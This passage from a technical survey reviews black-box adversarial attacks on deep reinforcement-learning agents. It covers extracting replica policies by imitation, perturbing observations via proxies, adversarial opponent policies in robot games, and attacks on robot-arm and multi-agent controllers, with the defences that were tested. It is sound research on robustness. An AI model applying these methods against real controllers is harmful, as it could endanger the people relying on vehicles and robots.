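CartPole is a much easier test of the replica than it looks, because it has only two actions and the worst one is normally whichever the victim would not choose. Assuming a perfect episode scores 500 points, the victims lasted only 9 to 22 steps, and the attacker interfered in 6 to 11 of them. An attacker could probably have done as well by reversing every push.

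The second attack tested whether perturbations transfer from the replica to the victim. It used the fast gradient sign method on the replica to alter an observation, then gave that observation to the victim. The table shows how many times this changed the victim's action per 500-step episode, averaged over 100 episodes.

| Victim's algorithm | Replica from 5,000 observations | From 2,500 | From 1,000 |
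|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 175.11 | 78.19 | 3.30 |
| A2C | 156.44 | 151.47 | 21.58 |
| PPO | 173.94 | 112.96 | 74.71 |

The best replicas changed about a third of the victim's actions. The DQN replica built from 1,000 observations changed fewer than 1%, although that much data had been ample for the first attack. An attacker who only needs to predict the victim's action can evidently use a much rougher proxy than one who needs gradients.

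Behzadan and Hsu suggest that a victim could defend itself by choosing at random among actions whose Q-values are within some tolerance of the best. (Their printed algorithm has the inequality reversed and would choose among the worse actions instead.) If the Q-values are 0.60 for a pass, 0.58 for a dribble and 0.20 for a shot, a tolerance of 0.05 would let the agent vary between passing and dribbling. They did not test the idea. With a discount factor of 0.99, losing 0.05 at every step could reduce the discounted return by as much as 5. An attacker could also learn the probabilities by recording the agent for longer.

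### What it means to extract a policy

Chen and colleagues formalise the connection with imitation. Their attacker runs the victim in its normal environment, sees each state and the action that follows, and knows nothing about the victim's architecture or training. They call an extraction successful if the replica's expected total reward is within δ of the victim's and the average distance between their actions is at most ξ. The two requirements differ because two CartPole agents can both keep the pole up for a whole episode while pushing in opposite directions much of the time. Similar actions matter more to an attacker than similar scores, because the attacker wants to reproduce the victim's mistakes.

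Their theorem says that an imitation algorithm with an average error of at most ε can carry out such an extraction under three conditions:

1. The imitator chooses from the same class of policies as the one that contains the victim.
2. The most reward that could depend on the actions where the two differ is less than δ.
3. The error ε is no greater than ξ.

The paper prints the third inequality the other way round, which would not guarantee the result, but the experiments set the two quantities equal. The second condition is a more serious problem. The proof compares both policies on the same sequence of states, so a wrong action loses only that step's reward. In a real episode, a wrong action also changes every state that follows. A replica that lets the pole fall at step 50 may differ from the victim in a single action worth one point, but it loses the remaining 450 points.

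Chen and colleagues take the first condition to mean that the attacker should use the victim's training algorithm, although the theorem does not require this, since different algorithms can train the same kind of network. This reading led them to test whether an agent's algorithm can be identified from its actions alone. They trained 50 agents with each of five algorithms, recorded 50 action sequences from each agent, and trained a recurrent network to identify the algorithm. On CartPole it was right 82.4% of the time on average, compared with 20% for guessing. It recognised PPO 99% of the time, but ACER, another actor-critic method, only 54% of the time.

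The sequences were split at random between training and testing, so the network may have partly learned to recognise individual agents. But it also did well on victims trained with different settings, averaging 78% to 80% when the learning rate or the amount of training changed and 72% when the victim had an extra layer.

Once the attacker has a likely algorithm, it trains the replica by generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which uses two networks. A discriminator receives states and actions and learns to predict whether the victim or the imitator chose the actions. The imitator learns by reinforcement learning and gets a higher reward when the discriminator attributes its actions to the victim. Each network has to improve as the other does.

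The researchers compared a PPO victim with its replica by giving both the same CartPole states and sampling 100 actions from each. The Jensen-Shannon divergence between their action distributions, which is zero when the distributions are identical, was below 0.05 on 97% of states. A new agent trained from scratch with the victim's algorithm behaved quite differently, so the replica had learned more than the behaviour common to PPO agents. Replicas matched the victim's reward less reliably. The researchers repeated the imitation until a replica matched it, but when they used PPO to imitate an ACER agent, no replica earned as much reward as the victim.

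In a test on Pong agents, perturbations made on a replica that used the victim's algorithm fooled the victim more often than those made on a proxy that used a different algorithm. This supports identifying the algorithm first, but it does not show that imitation helped, because the comparison left out a proxy trained from scratch with the victim's algorithm, which might have done as well.

Developers sometimes watermark an agent so they can recognise a stolen copy. They train it to give particular responses to a sequence of unusual states that never occur in normal use. Chen and colleagues' replicas performed as well as the watermarked CartPole agents in ordinary play but did not reproduce these responses, because the recordings contained none of the unusual states. Even if a replica did copy the watermark, it would only help to prove theft afterwards, so it poses little risk to an attacker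 who keeps the proxy private.

But the same gap in the recordings could help defenders, because a replica that fails to learn the watermark may also fail to learn other unusual responses, including some that an attack would need to predict.

Chen and colleagues propose that developers look for query patterns that suggest imitation, make the agent act more randomly, or use a secret training algorithm. They tested none of these. An attacker who only watches the victim sends no suspicious queries, so the first proposal would help only a developer who controls access.

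### Why an imitator makes a poor critic

A proxy can also serve as a practice opponent. In *Efficient and Insidious Adversaries in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, an undergraduate thesis that preceded Casper and colleagues' football experiments, Casper (2021) assumes that the attacker has recordings of the victim's ordinary matches and knows its reward function, but can rarely or never play against it. Casper compares this to attacking a self-driving car, where recordings of normal driving may be plentiful but each test on a real car is expensive.

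Plain GAIL is not well suited to learning this proxy. The imitator learns only from states the victim visited, so once a mistake takes it somewhere new, it has no guidance and stops being a realistic opponent. Its critic is also no use for estimating the victim's value, because it predicts the imitator's reward, which comes from fooling the discriminator. The critic's estimate will be high in a position where the victim always does the obvious thing, even if the victim is about to concede a goal.

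Casper's first remedy, GAIL-RL, adds the victim's recorded game rewards to the imitation rewards. It puts both on a common scale, then weights imitation at 0.75 and the game at 0.25. The game rewards encourage the imitator to play sensible football after it makes a mistake, and they give the critic some information about goals.

The critic is still mostly predicting imitation reward. Suppose the victim is about to score but is hard to imitate, so the position is worth 2 in game reward and −1 in imitation reward. The critic's estimate is 0.25 × 2 − 0.75 × 1 = −0.25. If the victim is in trouble but easy to imitate, and the two values are −2 and 1, the estimate is 0.25. The critic rates the second position higher, although the first is much better for the victim.

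### Looking for the victim's values in the discriminator

Casper's second method, Black-box Adversarial Q Estimation (BAQE), tries to recover the victim's Q-values from the discriminator instead. The discriminator gives each action a score f, and calculates the probability that the victim chose it as

D = eᶠ / (eᶠ + π_imitator(a | s))

A perfect discriminator would have eᶠ equal to the victim's own probability for the action, so f would be log π_victim(a | s). For a suitable reward function, this is also the action's advantage, meaning how much better it is than the victim's average choice in that state. The advantage can in turn be written in terms of value:

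A = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

An earlier algorithm, adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, uses a formula of this kind in its discriminator, with a network h in place of V. The network h learns the expert's value function as the discriminator is trained to recognise the expert's actions.

This does not work with recordings. If the victim passed, the recording shows the position after the pass but not the one that would have followed a shot. The discriminator has to judge the victim's pass and the imitator's shot using the same s and s′. In Casper's setting the reward depends only on the state, so the formula gives both actions the same score. BAQE therefore makes h depend on the action too:

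f = r(s) + γh(s′, a′) − h(s, a)

Casper argues that h will then converge to the victim's Q-function, but this is doubtful. If h were Q, and the victim's pass were worth 0.6 and the imitator's shot 0.2, the first two terms would average 0.6, which is what the pass led to. The pass would then score 0.6 − 0.6 = 0 and the shot 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4, so the worse action would look more like the victim's. The thesis also gives a second version of the formula with the two h terms swapped, which corrects the direction but no longer matches the relation between successive Q-values.

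The output of h might still be useful to an attacker. Casper notes that an adversary's network can learn to correct consistent errors in an estimate, so h's output would only need to vary with the victim's prospects.

### What the football proxies achieved

The thesis used the same football game as the later experiments, with two victims each trained for 20 million steps. Casper trained the imitators for 3 million steps, equivalent to 1,000 matches of 3,000 steps each, or about 83 hours of play.

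The GAIL-RL imitators agreed with their victims on the most likely action in 67% of states, for both victims. The BAQE-RL imitators, which also received a mixture of imitation and game rewards, agreed in 36% and 27%. Choosing at random among the 19 actions would give about 5% agreement. Always choosing the victim's most common action could give much more, but the thesis does not report that figure. Casper found that imitators tended to default to the most common actions, and prevented this by training the discriminator only on examples it got wrong. In early experiments, BAQE imitated better when it learned its own reward function instead of using the game's. Casper suspects that the victims were not playing to maximise the official reward.

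Casper used only the GAIL-RL imitators as practice opponents, training adversaries against them for 10 million steps and then having the adversaries play the real victims for another 5 million. The adversaries did well against the victims from the start, far better than adversaries with no practice. This result would be most useful to an attacker who cannot interact with the victim before the attack, because the adversaries' initial skill came entirely from a proxy and a simulator.

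Casper gives a good reason to be cautious. The victims were weak. They beat untrained agents by only about three goals a match, while adversaries that trained directly against them for 15 million steps beat them by about eleven. Those adversaries also did roughly as well against the other victim as against their own, which suggests that they had mostly learned general football skills. Practice against any opponent might have given the same head start. Testing this would require training adversaries for 10 million steps against an unrelated agent and comparing them with those that practised on the imitator.

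The thesis also compared learned proxies with the victim's actual networks as sources of information during play. Each adversary received predictions of the victim's action along with either a value estimate or, from BAQE-RL, a Q estimate for each of the 19 actions. After 5 million steps, there was some sign that the exact networks and the BAQE-RL models had helped. The GAIL-RL models did not clearly help, even though they predicted the victim's actions about twice as well as the BAQE-RL models did.

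Nineteen action values may be more useful than one value and a good prediction. The difference may also be due to chance, since Casper trained only two adversaries in each group and their results varied a great deal. The later football study does not resolve this, because it tested only the exact networks. The thesis therefore supports practising on a learned proxy more strongly than consulting one during a game, but neither finding is secure with only two runs per group.

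In a third experiment, the adversaries tried to beat the victim while acting like a normal player, so that they would be harder to detect, but they failed at both. Casper blames the measure of similarity, which becomes enormous when the adversary is very unlikely to take an action that the normal player might take. The measure sometimes exceeded 10²⁵, and may have distorted the reward even after Casper capped it.

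As a defence, Casper recommends restricting access to recordings of the agent, including recordings of harmless behaviour. A game company could do this. A taxi operator could keep its logs private, but it couldn't stop other drivers' cameras from recording its taxis. Those cameras would not record exactly what the taxis' own sensors perceived, however.

### Eavesdropping without the environment

All of these imitators learned with access to the victim's environment or to the victim itself. Inkawhich, Chen and Li (2019) assume neither in *Snooping Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Their attacker can intercept and alter the frames that reach the victim, and may observe its actions or rewards, but it cannot play the game. Their example is a vehicle that sends camera images over a wireless network to a server, which returns commands on a separate channel. If the vehicle's operator encrypts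 the command channel, the attacker may still be able to intercept the images.

The attacker trains a different proxy depending on what it can overhear.

| Signals available besides the frames | Proxy | What it learns to predict |
|---|---|---|
| None | Psychic | The next frame |
| Rewards | Assessor | The return from the current frame |
| Actions | Imitator | The victim's next action |
| Rewards and actions | Any of these | As above, with better timing of attacks |

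The psychic and the assessor have no policy. Inkawhich and colleagues argue that they can still help an attacker, because a perturbation depends on which parts of the image affect the network's output. A network that predicts the next frame in Breakout has to respond to the ball and the paddle, as the victim does. The proxy's gradient needs to match the victim's in direction but not in magnitude. The fast gradient sign method makes this requirement easier to meet, since it uses only the sign of each component of the gradient.

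They tested the proxies on DQN and PPO agents in Pong, Breakout, Space Invaders and Seaquest. Before these tests, they found that small random changes to the pixels made ordinary agents play badly, so an attack on such an agent may succeed simply because it adds noise. They therefore trained their victims with random noise until the agents could tolerate it, which makes their results more convincing than those of experiments without this precaution. Behzadan and Hsu, for example, did not report how often random noise of the same size changed their victims' actions.

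The researchers' benchmark was an attacker who had access to the game and trained a separate agent with the victim's algorithm. The imitator did about as much damage as this benchmark agent in all four games, even though the imitator's architecture differed from the victim's. The assessor generally needed larger perturbations. The psychic was usually weakest, but it roughly matched the imitator and the benchmark agent in Breakout. In that game, the next frame depends only on the current frame and the victim's action, so predicting the frame amounts to predicting the action. In Pong and Seaquest, much of what moves on the screen is outside the victim's control.

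An attack that adjusts each perturbation over several gradient steps did no better than the single-step method. Inkawhich and colleagues suggest that the extra steps tailor the perturbation to features specific to the proxy. An attacker using a learned proxy may therefore do better to stop early, while one with the victim's weights can keep refining the perturbation.

An attacker who observes both actions and rewards can also choose when to attack. For each possible action, one network predicts the next frame and the assessor estimates that frame's value. If the values differ widely, the attacker perturbs the current frame. This worked much better than attacking at random moments, but less well than timing the attack with an agent that had learned the game by trial and error. The assessor had seen the results of only one policy, and those results provide little evidence about what would have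 happened after a different action.

These proxies need a lot of data. The researchers collected 100,000 frames at a time, trained on them for 30 passes in batches of 64, and repeated this until they reached 2.5 million training iterations. If each iteration was one batch, the attacker would have to record more than 5 million frames.

Encrypting the actions and rewards would leave the attacker with only the psychic. Encrypting and authenticating the camera feed would be much more effective, because the attacker could not read the frames or replace them undetected. This protection would not help against someone who had broken into the camera itself.

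### Demonstrations of the task

The newest of these attacks, from *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (2026), starts with 20 recorded episodes, about 6,000 steps, of a controller performing the task safely. This controller need not be the victim. The attacker also needs a simulator for the same task, including the task's rewards. The victims are controllers trained to earn reward while limiting a separate measure of unsafe behaviour, which the attacker tries to raise.

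It trains three networks. The first learns to tell states in the demonstrations, labelled −1, from states that the attacker's own agent visits, labelled +1. The second predicts the next observation from the current one and an action. The third is the attacker's agent, which learns to earn the task's reward while avoiding states that the first network scores highly. This agent becomes the proxy. To attack, the researchers look for the perturbation δ that maximises

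score(next(o, π_proxy(o + δ)))

For a car, the attacker predicts what the proxy would do if it saw the altered observation, where that action would take the car, and how much the result would differ from the demonstrations. It predicts the car's movement from the true observation o, because the perturbation changes what the controller perceives, not where the car is. The attacker takes 25 gradient steps through its own three networks, then sends the altered observation to the victim.

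The score measures unfamiliarity, which is only an indirect sign of danger. A car stopped in an unusual place may be safe. The attack still worked well in tests on simulated cars and drones, with five victims and three sizes of perturbation for each. It caused more unsafe behaviour than any other attack with the same access in 12 of the 15 combinations. In 7 of those 12, it also beat attacks that could use the victim's own reward and cost critics.

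The proxy practises for only 12,000 steps in the simulator and never learns to copy recorded actions. It resembles the victim because both have learned to do the same task without straying into unusual states. Together with the psychic's success in Breakout, this suggests that an attacker may sometimes get useful gradients from a proxy that has learned the same task, even if it doesn't closely imitate the victim. Keeping logs private might then not protect a developer, since demonstrations from a similar controller might work just as well.

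The most useful defence the study tested was training that discourages the controller from changing its action when its observation changes slightly. This reduced the unsafe behaviour that the attack caused. Training the controller against attacks gave inconsistent protection, as did contaminating the demonstrations before releasing them, which was the only defence aimed at spoiling the attacker's proxy.

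## The case that no proxy is needed

Building a learned proxy requires recordings and training time, and the proxy may not share the victim's weaknesses. Some researchers think the attacker can skip the proxy and practise on the victim directly. An attacker who already knows which input the victim relies on too heavily may need hardly any practice, as in Saleh and colleagues' attack using false traffic reports.

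### Beating a robot by lying down

Gleave and colleagues first made this case with four games between simulated robots. Each robot observes the position, speed and contact forces of its own joints, and the position of its opponent's joints. Another team had trained the victims against old versions of their opponents for between 680 and 1,360 million steps. Gleave and colleagues trained each adversary against one frozen victim for 20 million steps, less than 3% of the victim's training. The adversary received a reward only at the end of a game, positive for a win and negative for a loss or draw.

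They trained five adversaries against each victim and tested the best one over 1,000 games.

| Game | Adversary's task | Result |
|---|---|---|
| You Shall Not Pass | Stop a runner from reaching a line | Won 86%; a normal blocker won 47% |
| Kick and Defend | Keep a penalty kick out of the goal | Beat most victims more often than normal goalkeepers did |
| Sumo, human-shaped robots | Stay standing after the victim falls | First victim fell in 88% of games; adversaries won 62% and 45% against two others, less than the best normal opponents |
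| Sumo, four-legged robots | The same | Did poorly |

The blocker and the goalkeeper never stand up. They lie on the ground in contorted positions, and the runner often falls over without being touched. Lying down would lose a sumo match immediately, so the sumo adversary kneels in the middle of the ring, and the first victim falls while trying to tackle it.

Gleave and colleagues tested whether victims are simply bad at handling strange opponents by pitting them against opponents that moved at random or lay limp. These opponents won less than 1% of games in sumo and You Shall Not Pass, so strangeness alone does not explain the adversaries' success there. They won as many as 30% to 50% of games in Kick and Defend, which makes the adversary's success in that game less impressive.

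### Hiding the adversary from the victim

The adversary could still have been winning by physically obstructing the victim. Gleave and colleagues tested this by replacing the victim's view of its opponent with a fixed, typical starting position. The opponent was still there, but the victim could no longer see what it was doing.

In You Shall Not Pass, this masked runner did worse against a normal blocker, which won 78% of games against it, compared with 47% against the unmasked runner. Against the adversary, the masked runner won 99% of games, while the unmasked runner lost 86%. The adversary's body on the ground was therefore little physical obstacle. The adversary was winning through what the runner saw, which was in effect an observation attack carried out by moving its own body.

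The victim's activations support the same conclusion. Gleave and colleagues fitted a statistical model to the victim's activations in matches against a normal opponent. Under this model, the activations were least likely when the victim faced the adversary. Random opponents produced almost equally unlikely activations but seldom won in most types of game, so the adversary had to find particular unfamiliar positions that made the victim act badly.

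Gleave and colleagues suggest that an adversary has more scope to attack when it controls more of what the victim observes. The victim observes 24 numbers for the position of a human-shaped opponent and 15 for a four-legged one, and the attack worked much better on the human-shaped robots. But a four-legged robot is also harder to topple, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the extra numbers.

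### The cost of unlimited practice

A game of You Shall Not Pass lasts at most 500 steps, so 20 million steps amount to at least 40,000 games. Gleave and colleagues could play that many in about eight hours on four processor cores because the victims' weights were public and they could run several games at once. They used the weights only to run the victims and analyse them afterwards.

Someone limited to one game a minute against a hosted victim would need to play for four weeks without a break. With physical robots, 20 million steps at 50 steps a second would take more than four and a half days of continuous play and involve tens of thousands of falls.

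An attacker who can practise this much usually has a copy of the victim to run, which is the gray-box access assumed in the attack on KataGo. But the attack itself needs only the victim's actions in ordinary play, so a sealed program that gave no probabilities and could not accept arbitrary inputs would be enough. The attacker also doesn't need the copy during the real match.

### Rewarding the attacker for exploring

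The attacker learns little from much of this practice. An adversary rewarded only for winning may try variations on one poor strategy and never find the victim's weakness. Zheng and colleagues therefore add a reward for exploration. Their method, IMAP, does not train a proxy. Apart from practice against the victim, it needs only the environment's state and a signal of whether the victim succeeded.

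The adversary maximises

J = J_attack + τ · J_explore

where J_attack rises as the victim succeeds less often. Zheng and colleagues tried four versions of J_explore:

- State coverage rewards the adversary for producing a wide variety of situations in its latest games.
- Policy coverage compares new situations with everything seen since training began.
- The risk version rewards it for drawing the victim towards a chosen state, by default the victim's starting position.
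- Divergence rewards it for acting differently from its own earlier versions.

To judge how new a situation is, the first two versions measure its distance from similar situations already on record.

Exploration can become a distraction once the adversary has found a weakness. Zheng and colleagues therefore set τ = 1 / (1 + λ) and adjust λ after each round of training:

λ_new = λ_old − η · (change in J_attack)

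Suppose λ is 0 and η is 5. If the adversary's win rate falls by 0.1, λ rises to 0.5 and τ falls from 1 to 0.67, which shifts the adversary's effort back towards winning.

With policy coverage and this adjustment, the adversary won 83.91% of games in You Shall Not Pass, compared with 59.64% for Gleave and colleagues' method. The new blocker also learned to intercept the runner instead of lying down. In Kick and Defend, the adversary won 56.96% of games, compared with 47.02% for the older method. However, the 59.64% comes from Zheng and colleagues' rerun of the older method. Gleave and colleagues had reported 86% with the best of five adversaries. IMAP may therefore improve on the older method more by finding a good attack reliably than by finding a stronger one.

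In these games, J_explore rewards the adversary for reaching new positions and for moving the victim into new ones. When Zheng and colleagues removed the second reward, the win rate in You Shall Not Pass dropped to about 60%. The method apparently depends on seeing the victim's position and movement, which is easy in a simulator but harder for someone watching a real robot.

Zheng and colleagues also used IMAP to perturb observations. One victim, a simulated walker, scored 0.95 without interference. The risk version reduced its score to −0.04 after 500,000 steps of practice, while SA-RL, the earlier attack on simulated robots, reduced it only to 0.85. But the risk version had no effect on two of the other eight victims. They recommend trying all four versions, each of which requires another round of practice against the victim.

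### Making the victim imitate the attacker

An attacker may want the victim to do something specific, such as drive to a particular shop. In *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Behavior Manipulation*, Yamabe, Fukuchi and Sakuma (2024) alter the victim's observations until it imitates a demonstration supplied by the attacker. This reverses the usual role of imitation learning in these attacks, which is to train a proxy that imitates the victim.

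If the attacker's policy ν replaces the true state s with a false one ŝ, and the victim follows its policy π, the victim's overall behaviour is

P(a | s) = Σ_ŝ ν(ŝ | s) · π(a | ŝ)

Suppose a robot arm pushes a window shut with probability 0.9 when it sees the true state and 0.2 when it sees a certain false one. If the attacker shows it the false state three-quarters of the time and the true state otherwise, the arm pushes with probability 0.75 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.375. The attacker doesn't need to know the 0.9 or the 0.2. As in GAIL, the attacker earns more reward when a discriminator cannot distinguish the arm's behaviour from the demonstrations, and any standard reinforcement-learning algorithm can use that reward to improve the attacker's policy ν.

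Yamabe and colleagues tested a black-box attacker, which sees the victim's observations and actions, and a "no-box" attacker, which sees only the observations. The no-box attacker's discriminator therefore classifies transitions from one state to the next. The victims were simulated robot arms, and the attacker tried to make each one do the opposite of what it had learned. Each perturbation could change an input by up to 0.3 standard deviations.

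The table gives the average reward for the attacker's chosen task. The two attacks that had access to the weights are a gradient attack that treats each step separately and PA-AD, which also had the reward function for the chosen task.

| Chosen task | Arm trained for it | No-box attack | Gradient attack, with weights | PA-AD, with weights | Random noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close a drawer | 4,868 | 4,626 | 2,891 | 3,768 | 1,069 |
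| Close a window | 4,543 | 4,036 | 1,666 | 4,255 | 947 |
| Unlock a door | 4,690 | 3,123 | 531 | 3,295 | 391 |
| Lock a door | 3,845 | 1,906 | 640 | 763 | 589 |
| Open a window | 4,508 | 557 | 515 | 493 | 322 |

The no-box attack beat the gradient attack on all ten tasks and PA-AD on six. It failed at some tasks, such as opening a window, as did every other attack. Yamabe and colleagues think the required movements were too different from what those victims normally did. They also report that the no-box attack is less effective when the victim sees images.

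The "no-box" attacker has more information than the term implies. The simulated arm is deterministic, so the attacker can largely infer the victim's action from the next state. The attacker must also run the victim repeatedly while altering its observations, and must supply demonstrations of the chosen task. Twenty demonstration episodes were enough, and four worked nearly as well, but they came from a policy fully trained for that task.

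Keeping the weights secret does not stop this attack, so the defence has to change how the victim behaves. The most effective approach was to make the victim less sensitive to small changes in its observation, as with the demonstration-guided attacks. This cut the attacker's best reward in the window-closing attack from 4,505 to about 485. A variant that relaxed the restriction on sensitivity later in each episode preserved more of the victim's normal performance, but gave no protection against the drawer-closing attack.

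### Attacks by bystanders

All of these attackers either oppose the victim directly or alter its observations. *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* instead uses neutral agents, which are units belonging to neither army in StarCraft II and other cars in a driving simulator.

These attackers do not know the victim's rewards, so the researchers define ways in which its task can fail, such as damage or delay, and weight them by hand. The attackers see only their surroundings, but they learn the outcome and the condition of every victim at the end of each episode. A recurrent network M estimates how much each step contributed to the failure. Training adjusts M to reduce

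(R_total − Σₜ M(oₜ))²

where R_total is the score for the whole episode and oₜ is what the attackers observed at step t. If an episode scores 10 and the network's estimates add up to 7, the loss is 9. The attackers can then learn from an estimated reward at every step instead of waiting for the final result.

| Scenario | Victims' success without attack | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| StarCraft, one soldier a side | 100% | 4% |
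| StarCraft, one large unit against 30 small ones | 100% | 10% |
| StarCraft, eight soldiers a side | 95% | 8% |
| StarCraft, mixed armies of ten | 96% | 0% |
| Motorway | 100% | 12% |
| Road junction | 72% | 28% |

The victims in the StarCraft games had trained alongside neutral units that moved at random, so they had never met one that was trying to make them fail. In the driving tests, the attackers controlled three of the eight cars on the motorway and three of the six at the junction. A real attacker would rarely control such a large share of the cars, and the researchers found in StarCraft that attacks with fewer agents were less effective.

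The attackers also need much more practice than in Gleave and colleagues' experiments. On the map with eight soldiers a side, two attackers needed about 2 million episodes with the estimated reward and 18 million with an older reward design. If an episode with the real victims took ten seconds, even 2 million would take more than seven months. Although the attackers know little about the victims, they could hardly learn to beat them without a simulator containing something that behaves like them.

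### Breaking up a team without modelling its members

Andam and colleagues attack without copying the victims' networks. They target teams of agents that must cooperate, and make the agents' observations disagree. If two robots have to catch the same object, an attacker can make each see it in a slightly different place without knowing how either robot chooses its actions.

Their first attack, Misalign, requires the attacker to read and alter the agents' observations. It records 5,000 steps and trains a network f to predict each agent's observation from those of its teammates. It then looks for small changes δ that make the prediction as wrong as possible:

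maximise (1/n) Σᵢ ‖f(o₋ᵢ + δ₋ᵢ) − (oᵢ + δᵢ)‖²

Here oᵢ is agent i's observation, o₋ᵢ is the other agents' observations, and n is the number of agents. The attacker takes ten gradient steps through f, which models how the observations relate to one another and contains nothing about the agents' policies.

The second attack, Hadamard, cannot read the observations. It changes each agent's observations by a different pattern of increases and decreases. The patterns are perpendicular, so they push the agents' observations in unrelated directions. With four inputs, one agent might receive (ε, ε, ε, ε) and another (ε, −ε, ε, −ε). Multiplying these two patterns entry by entry and adding the results gives zero, which shows that they are perpendicular.

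Andam and colleagues tested both attacks on 22 tasks that involved gathering food, moving shelves in a warehouse or fighting in StarCraft. In six of the ten food-gathering tasks, at least one of the two attacks matched or beat an attack that used an imitation of the victims. Misalign also beat the imitation attack at many perturbation sizes in most of the StarCraft tasks, and in two it came close to an attack that used the victims' weights. Hadamard generally beat random noise in the food and warehouse tasks, but barely improved on it in three StarCraft tasks.

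The imitation attack also had only 5,000 steps of data, and some learned proxies need far more. The comparison therefore favours Misalign when the attacker has a short recording, but it does not show which attack would work better with a long one. Misalign gained little from more data, and 1,000 steps were often enough.

The attacks can also slow a team that eventually finishes its task. In one food-gathering task, Misalign made episodes 6% longer when it could change each input by 0.1, and 286% longer when it could change each by 0.75. Misalign can also select which agents to attack, and it remained strong when it altered the observations of only half the team. But these attacks require tampering with several agents' inputs at once, and Andam and colleagues leave open how an attacker would do this.

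### What a proxy adds to practice

The best direct evidence against this view comes from *Adversarial Policy Training against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2021), which added a learned proxy to Gleave and colleagues' method. The attacker knows the victim's observations and actions, and uses them to fit one network that imitates the victim's policy and another that predicts how the state will change.

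The attacker uses the proxy to estimate how much the victim's choice at each moment depends on the adversary's actions. For example, if the victim is a runner reacting to an adversary that blocks its way, a small movement by the blocker may change the runner's next step, but the blocker has little influence while the runner is mostly reacting to its own loss of balance. The training objective gives the adversary extra credit for changing the victim's predicted action, with more credit at moments when the victim's choice depends more on the adversary.

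| Measure | With the proxy | Practice alone |
|---|---|---|
| Average win rate, simulated robot games | 60% | 50% |
| Win rate, Pong | 100% | 90% |
| Training iterations to win half the robot games | 11 million | 20 million |
| Training iterations to win half the Pong games | 1.0 million | 1.3 million |

Zheng and colleagues call the improvement from using a proxy marginal. They point out that Wu and colleagues' 60% win rate in You Shall Not Pass is almost the same as the 59% that Zheng's group got by rerunning the method without a proxy. But that comparison mixes results from two studies, and reported win rates for the plain method in this game range from 59% to 86%. Wu and colleagues' own comparison is more informative. It shows a moderate gain in wins, with 45% less practice needed for the robot games.

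That saving is smaller than the tenfold one Casper and colleagues achieved by reading the victim's activations, but Wu and colleagues' attacker needs no access to the victim's network. It can fit the proxy to the games it is already playing, so the proxy need not require extra contact with the victim. Saving 9 million iterations may not justify the added complexity for an attacker with a private copy of the victim and plenty of computing power, but it could make the attack possible for one who has to play a hosted victim.

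## How closely the proxy must match the victim

How closely a proxy must match its victim depends on what the attacker does with it. An attacker who searches ahead needs it to predict the victim's next action. An attacker who alters the victim's observations needs its gradients to point in the right direction, and may not care which action the proxy would choose.

### Ways to measure closeness

Action agreement is the easiest measure to compute, but it ignores probabilities. Suppose the football victim and the proxy can each either pass or shoot. If the victim passes with probability 0.8 and the proxy with probability 0.55, they agree on the most likely action, although the proxy shoots more than twice as often. With passing probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49, they would count as disagreeing despite behaving almost identically.

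Total variation compares the probabilities themselves. For a victim with action probabilities p and a proxy with probabilities q, it is

TV(p, q) = ½ Σₐ |p(a) − q(a)|

This measure ranges from 0, when the two distributions are identical, to 1, when no action is possible under both. It is 0.25 for the pair that agreed and 0.02 for the pair that disagreed.

Machine-learning papers more often use the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence:

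KL(p‖q) = Σₐ p(a) · log(p(a) / q(a))

KL divergence is unreliable when a probability is close to zero because it depends on the ratio of the two models' probabilities. Suppose the victim shoots once in 1,000 moves and the proxy never does. The KL divergence is infinite, although the total variation is only 0.001. If the two models are swapped in the formula, the KL divergence is also 0.001. Total variation is at most √(KL/2), so a small KL divergence guarantees a small total variation, but a large KL divergence may reflect a single rare action. Casper ran into a similar problem when trying to train inconspicuous adversaries.

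Chen and colleagues used the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which compares each distribution with the average of the two and is always finite. Their threshold of 0.05 is looser than it looks. Suppose a CartPole victim pushes left 65% of the time in some state and its replica does so 35% of the time. On the usual definition, with natural logarithms, their divergence is 0.046, even though they prefer opposite actions and their total variation is 0.30. (The paper prints a formula that gives twice the usual value. Even on that version, 61% and 39% would pass.)

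Value error is the difference between the proxy's estimate of the return and the return the victim later collects. An attacker who attacks only in the most valuable tenth of states needs the proxy only to rank states correctly, so a proxy whose estimates are all 0.5 too high still works. The same proxy would mislead an attacker who uses a fixed threshold, as Kos and Song did when they attacked every frame with an estimate above 1.4.

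Gradient alignment is the cosine of the angle between the two models' gradients, g for the victim and h for the proxy:

alignment = (g · h) / (|g| |h|)

The cosine similarity between the proxy's and the victim's gradients is 1 when they point the same way, whatever their lengths, and 0 when they are perpendicular. Inkawhich and colleagues define their ideal proxy in nearly these terms, but an attacker cannot train a proxy to maximize this similarity directly because that would require the victim's gradients.

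A proxy that usually chooses the same action as the victim can still have poorly aligned gradients. Suppose two sensors on a robot always give the same reading in normal operation. The victim uses only the first, while the proxy has learned to use only the second. The victim and proxy choose the same action in every recorded state, but their gradients are (1, 0) and (0, 1). An attacker who follows the proxy's gradient alters only the second sensor's reading, which has no effect on the victim. Conversely, a proxy that adds a large constant to the victim's score for one action has exactly the right gradients but may choose the wrong action nearly everywhere.

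| What the attacker does with the proxy | Closeness that matters most |
|---|---|
| Predicts a victim that always plays its most likely action | Action agreement |
| Predicts a victim that chooses at random | Total variation |
| Practises against the proxy | Total variation, in the states that the attack reaches |
| Chooses when to strike | Value error, or only the ranking of states |
| Alters observations | Gradient alignment |

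### The worst case for a practice opponent

A short calculation gives the worst case for an attacker who practises against a proxy and then plays the victim. It assumes that the total variation between the proxy and the victim is at most ε in every state, that the adversary has stopped learning, and that the practice game has the same rules as the real one. Here ε is the mismatch between the models, not the size of a perturbation.

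The practice match and the real match can be modeled as running side by side on the same random numbers. In some position, the victim passes with probability 0.8 and the proxy with probability 0.7. Both models get the same random number between 0 and 1, and each passes if the number is below its own probability. They act differently only if the number falls between 0.7 and 0.8, which happens with probability 0.1, equal to their total variation. A similar arrangement exists for any number of actions, so the two models can always make the same move with probability at least 1 − ε.

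While the moves are the same, both matches are in the same state and the adversary does the same thing in each. The chance that they stay identical through all H of the victim's moves is at least (1 − ε)^H, and identical matches have the same winner. The adversary's chances of winning therefore differ by at most

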